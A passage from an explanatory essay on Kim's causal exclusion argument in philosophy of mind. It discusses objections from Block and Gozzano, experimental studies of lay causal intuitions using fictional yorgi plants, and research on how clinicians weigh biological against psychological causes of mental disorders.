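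A defender of exclusion could argue in reverse that, because cancer kills, there must be a lowest level. But then medical evidence could settle a question in particle physics, which is no more believable than the lawyer's defence. The original argument is weaker at its first step, which assumes that the properties at each level are distinct from those below them. Kim came to deny this.

### Wholes, parts and realisers

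Kim's first reply, in 1998, was that his critics had confused the relation between a whole and its parts with the relation between a property and its realiser in the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a 10-kilogram table made of a 6-kilogram top and a 4-kilogram pedestal. The table can make a scale read 10 kilograms and neither part can do so alone, so the table's weight has a power that neither part's weight has. Kim held that exclusion arises only between properties of the same thing. In *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, Gozzano (2008) explains that for Kim a person's weight, beliefs and nationality belong to one level because all are properties of that person, while a property of the person's cells belongs to a lower level.

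We can test this reply on the laptop. No single transistor can sort a thousand names, but the laptop can, because its transistors have certain charges and are connected in a certain way. Kim called the property of having such parts, arranged in such a way, a micro-based property. It belongs to the laptop and not to any transistor, so Kim can say that it has powers of its own. On this view, the engineer's explanation doesn't compete with explanations that cite individual transistors. But running Bubblesort is also a property of the laptop, and it is related to the laptop's electrical pattern as *M* is to *N*, so the programmer's explanation still faces exclusion.

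The transistors, acting together, could exclude even the engineer's explanation. Similarly, the table's top and pedestal are together enough to make the scale read 10 kilograms. It does not read 20, as it would if the table added its own weight to theirs. Block objects more generally that Kim's distinction stops causal powers draining from Socrates to his cells, but not from his mental properties to his biochemical ones, and from those to his atomic ones, since Socrates has all these properties. Kim acknowledged that exclusion between properties of one thing remained a problem.

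Gozzano raises a further problem for Kim's restriction of dependence to properties of the same thing. The firing of a person's nerve fibres is a property of the fibres, so it is at a lower level than the person's pain. The pain would then not depend on the firing in the way the exclusion argument requires, and it could vary while the firing stayed the same. If Kim avoids this by allowing dependence to cross levels, he loses his reason for thinking that the argument does not extend beyond the mind.

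Kim's better answer was to identify a micro-based property with the properties and relations of the parts. The laptop's electrical pattern is identical to its transistors being charged and connected in that way, just as water is H₂O, so neither can exclude the other as a cause. If such identities hold at every level, causal power doesn't drain away to lower levels, even if there is no lowest level. One objection, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is hard to see how one pattern could be identical with many transistors.

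Block raises a different objection, that the same higher-level property can have different compositions. Jade, for example, can be either of two minerals, nephrite or jadeite. Similarly, the laptop would sort names as before if a technician replaced its memory with a type that stores information differently.

Kim's usual response was to split the higher-level property, as he split pain. He argued that if sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans because of how our brains are wired, we should not expect the same of Martians with different wiring. By the same reasoning, each type of hardware would have its own property of running Bubblesort.

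Block asks what justifies the splitting, since the same laws of motion apply to rigid bodies whether they are made of diamond or glass. The laptop example gives a similar reason to doubt the splitting. If the thousand names start in reverse order, Bubblesort needs 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons on any hardware. Mergesort, which sorts short lists and combines them, needs fewer than 10,000. If a phone and a laptop with quite different chips both take a long time to sort the names, the programmer can give one explanation for both. If we split the property, we have to either treat it as a coincidence that each type of hardware needs the same number of comparisons, or explain it by the fact that they are all running Bubblesort.

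Kim could say, as he did about decisions, that one concept applies to all these machines because their different physical properties play the same role. But then it is unclear why playing that role should not count as a property that matters. Block would rather accept causes at many levels. Like Sider, he rejects the idea that causes must share a fixed amount of work, because he thinks there can be causal laws at several levels. In *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), Kim replied to Block and described the argument's original target as one popular view of the mind and its relation to the physical. But the argument could still apply more widely than he intended.

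### Do people find the principle intuitive?

Kim also defended the exclusion of higher-level causes by appeal to "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation", and he thought the exclusion principle was almost true by definition. Experiments can bear on this defence. If the principle is part of what "cause" means, competent speakers should be reluctant to name both a property and its realiser as causes. If they are not reluctant, Kim loses this support for the principle, although it could still follow from a good theory of causation. Reluctance would not prove the principle either, because common intuitions can be wrong, as when people expect a heavy stone to fall much faster than a light one.

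*Experiments on Causal Exclusion* (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo 2022) reports three such experiments with people in the United States, recruited online. In the main story, participants were scientists studying plants called yorgis on a fictional planet. Lizards that eat yorgis get arteritis, a condition in which small tears form in the arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which bump against the artery walls and crack them. Others read that yorgis can consist either of alpha-molecules or of sharp-edged beta-molecules, which cut the walls. All then read that a lizard had eaten Y38, an alpha yorgi, and become ill.

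The first experiment had 68 participants, some of whom read a similar story about rocks that bounce. They had to choose whether Y38 caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. When all yorgis had the same molecules, participants clearly preferred the molecular answer. When there were two kinds, they showed no significant preference. If they had shared Kim's view, multiple realisation should have made them less willing to cite being a yorgi, but it made them more willing. Because they had to pick one answer, the experiment could not show whether they thought the other was false.

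In the second experiment, 322 participants could say that both answers were true. Blanchard and colleagues also varied the question, asking why Y38 "made the difference", "caused" the illness or "physically produced" it, because some philosophers think that exclusion is plausible only if causing means producing. In the third experiment, with 218 participants, they made the illness multiply realisable too. Alpha yorgis stretched the artery walls and beta yorgis made tiny holes in them, and either condition counted as arteritis. A lizard ate a beta yorgi and developed holes in its artery walls, and participants had to explain both the arteritis and the holes.

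The table gives the answers of participants who read about two kinds of molecule and agreed that a yorgi (or a rock, in some versions of the second experiment) is nothing more than an assemblage of its molecules or particles.

| Effect and wording | Both answers true | Only the molecules | Only the kind of thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, "made the difference" | 55% | 23% | 23% |
| Experiment 2, "caused" | 70% | 10% | 20% |
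| Experiment 2, "physically produced" | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Experiment 3, arteritis, "made the difference" | 52% | 30% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, arteritis, "caused" | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Experiment 3, arteritis, "physically produced" | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Experiment 3, holes, "made the difference" | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Experiment 3, holes, "caused" | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Experiment 3, holes, "physically produced" | 24% | 71% | 6% |

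When the effect was arteritis, most participants accepted both answers under every wording, including "physically produced". This counts against Kim's claim about ordinary understanding. It also gives only modest support to List and Menzies, who argued that a higher-level cause often excludes its realiser. A larger share of participants named only the kind of plant or rock when it had two realisers, but that share was still a minority.

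The answers about the holes bear on a second version of Kim's argument, on which a yorgi can cause arteritis only by causing whatever realises the arteritis on that occasion. If the molecules are enough for the holes and exclude everything else, then being a yorgi causes neither the holes nor the arteritis. About two thirds of these participants said that only the molecules explained the holes, which looks more favourable to Kim. But they had a simpler reason for saying so, because some yorgis stretched the artery walls instead, so being a yorgi was not enough for holes. When all yorgis had the same molecules and made holes, more than 80 per cent accepted both explanations, though Kim could say that being a yorgi was then the same property as having those molecules.

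Participants also gave little support to the idea that a cause of arteritis must cause the holes that realise it. Those who thought that being a yorgi caused the arteritis were no more likely to think it caused the holes than to deny that it did. They seem to have distinguished a general feature of the effect from a specific one, as Lei Zhong did.

We cannot infer from these results how participants would describe Lena. Blanchard and colleagues avoided mental examples because many people may not be physicalists about the mind. Their stories also had only two realisers each and described the mechanisms in detail, and people may be less willing to cite a realiser when there are a great many. Participants could also accept both answers without believing in two causes. They may have thought that Y38's being a yorgi and its being made of those molecules were one thing, much as Robb thinks that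 a deciding and a firing are one instance. In that case they were not rejecting Kim's principle.

### Clinicians and the causes of mental disorders

There is evidence that clinicians who treat mental disorders see biological and psychological explanations as competing. Ahn, Proctor and Flanagan (2009), in *Mental Health Clinicians' Beliefs About the Biological, Psychological, and Environmental Bases of Mental Disorders*, asked clinicians to rate how far each disorder had biological, psychological and environmental causes. The more biological they thought a disorder was, the less psychological or environmental they thought it was. They rated autism among the most biological disorders and adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, among the least. They also expected medication to work better for disorders they considered biological, and psychotherapy to work better for the others.

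This resembles exclusion, but the ratings compare one disorder with another. A clinician can consider autism more biological than adjustment disorder without thinking that a biological cause rules out a psychological one in a particular patient. Many of the causes clinicians consider are also separate from each other. An inherited vulnerability and a bereavement can combine to bring on depression, and if one contributes more, the other may contribute less. *M* and *N* are not related in this way. A clinician would be applying Kim's principle if she learned which neurons realised a patient's despair and concluded from this that despair was not why he stayed in bed.

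The judgements also depend on how the case is described. Nancy Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of framing on clinicians' judgments of the biological basis of behaviors*, found that clinicians considered symptoms more biological and less psychological when the description was abstract than when it concerned a particular person. They also expected medication to work better for symptoms described abstractly. Changing the description does not change what causes a symptom, so these ratings are poor evidence that biological and psychological causes compete. If physicalism is true, psychotherapy that works also changes the patient's brain, so a disorder's biological basis is not by itself a reason to expect psychotherapy to fail.
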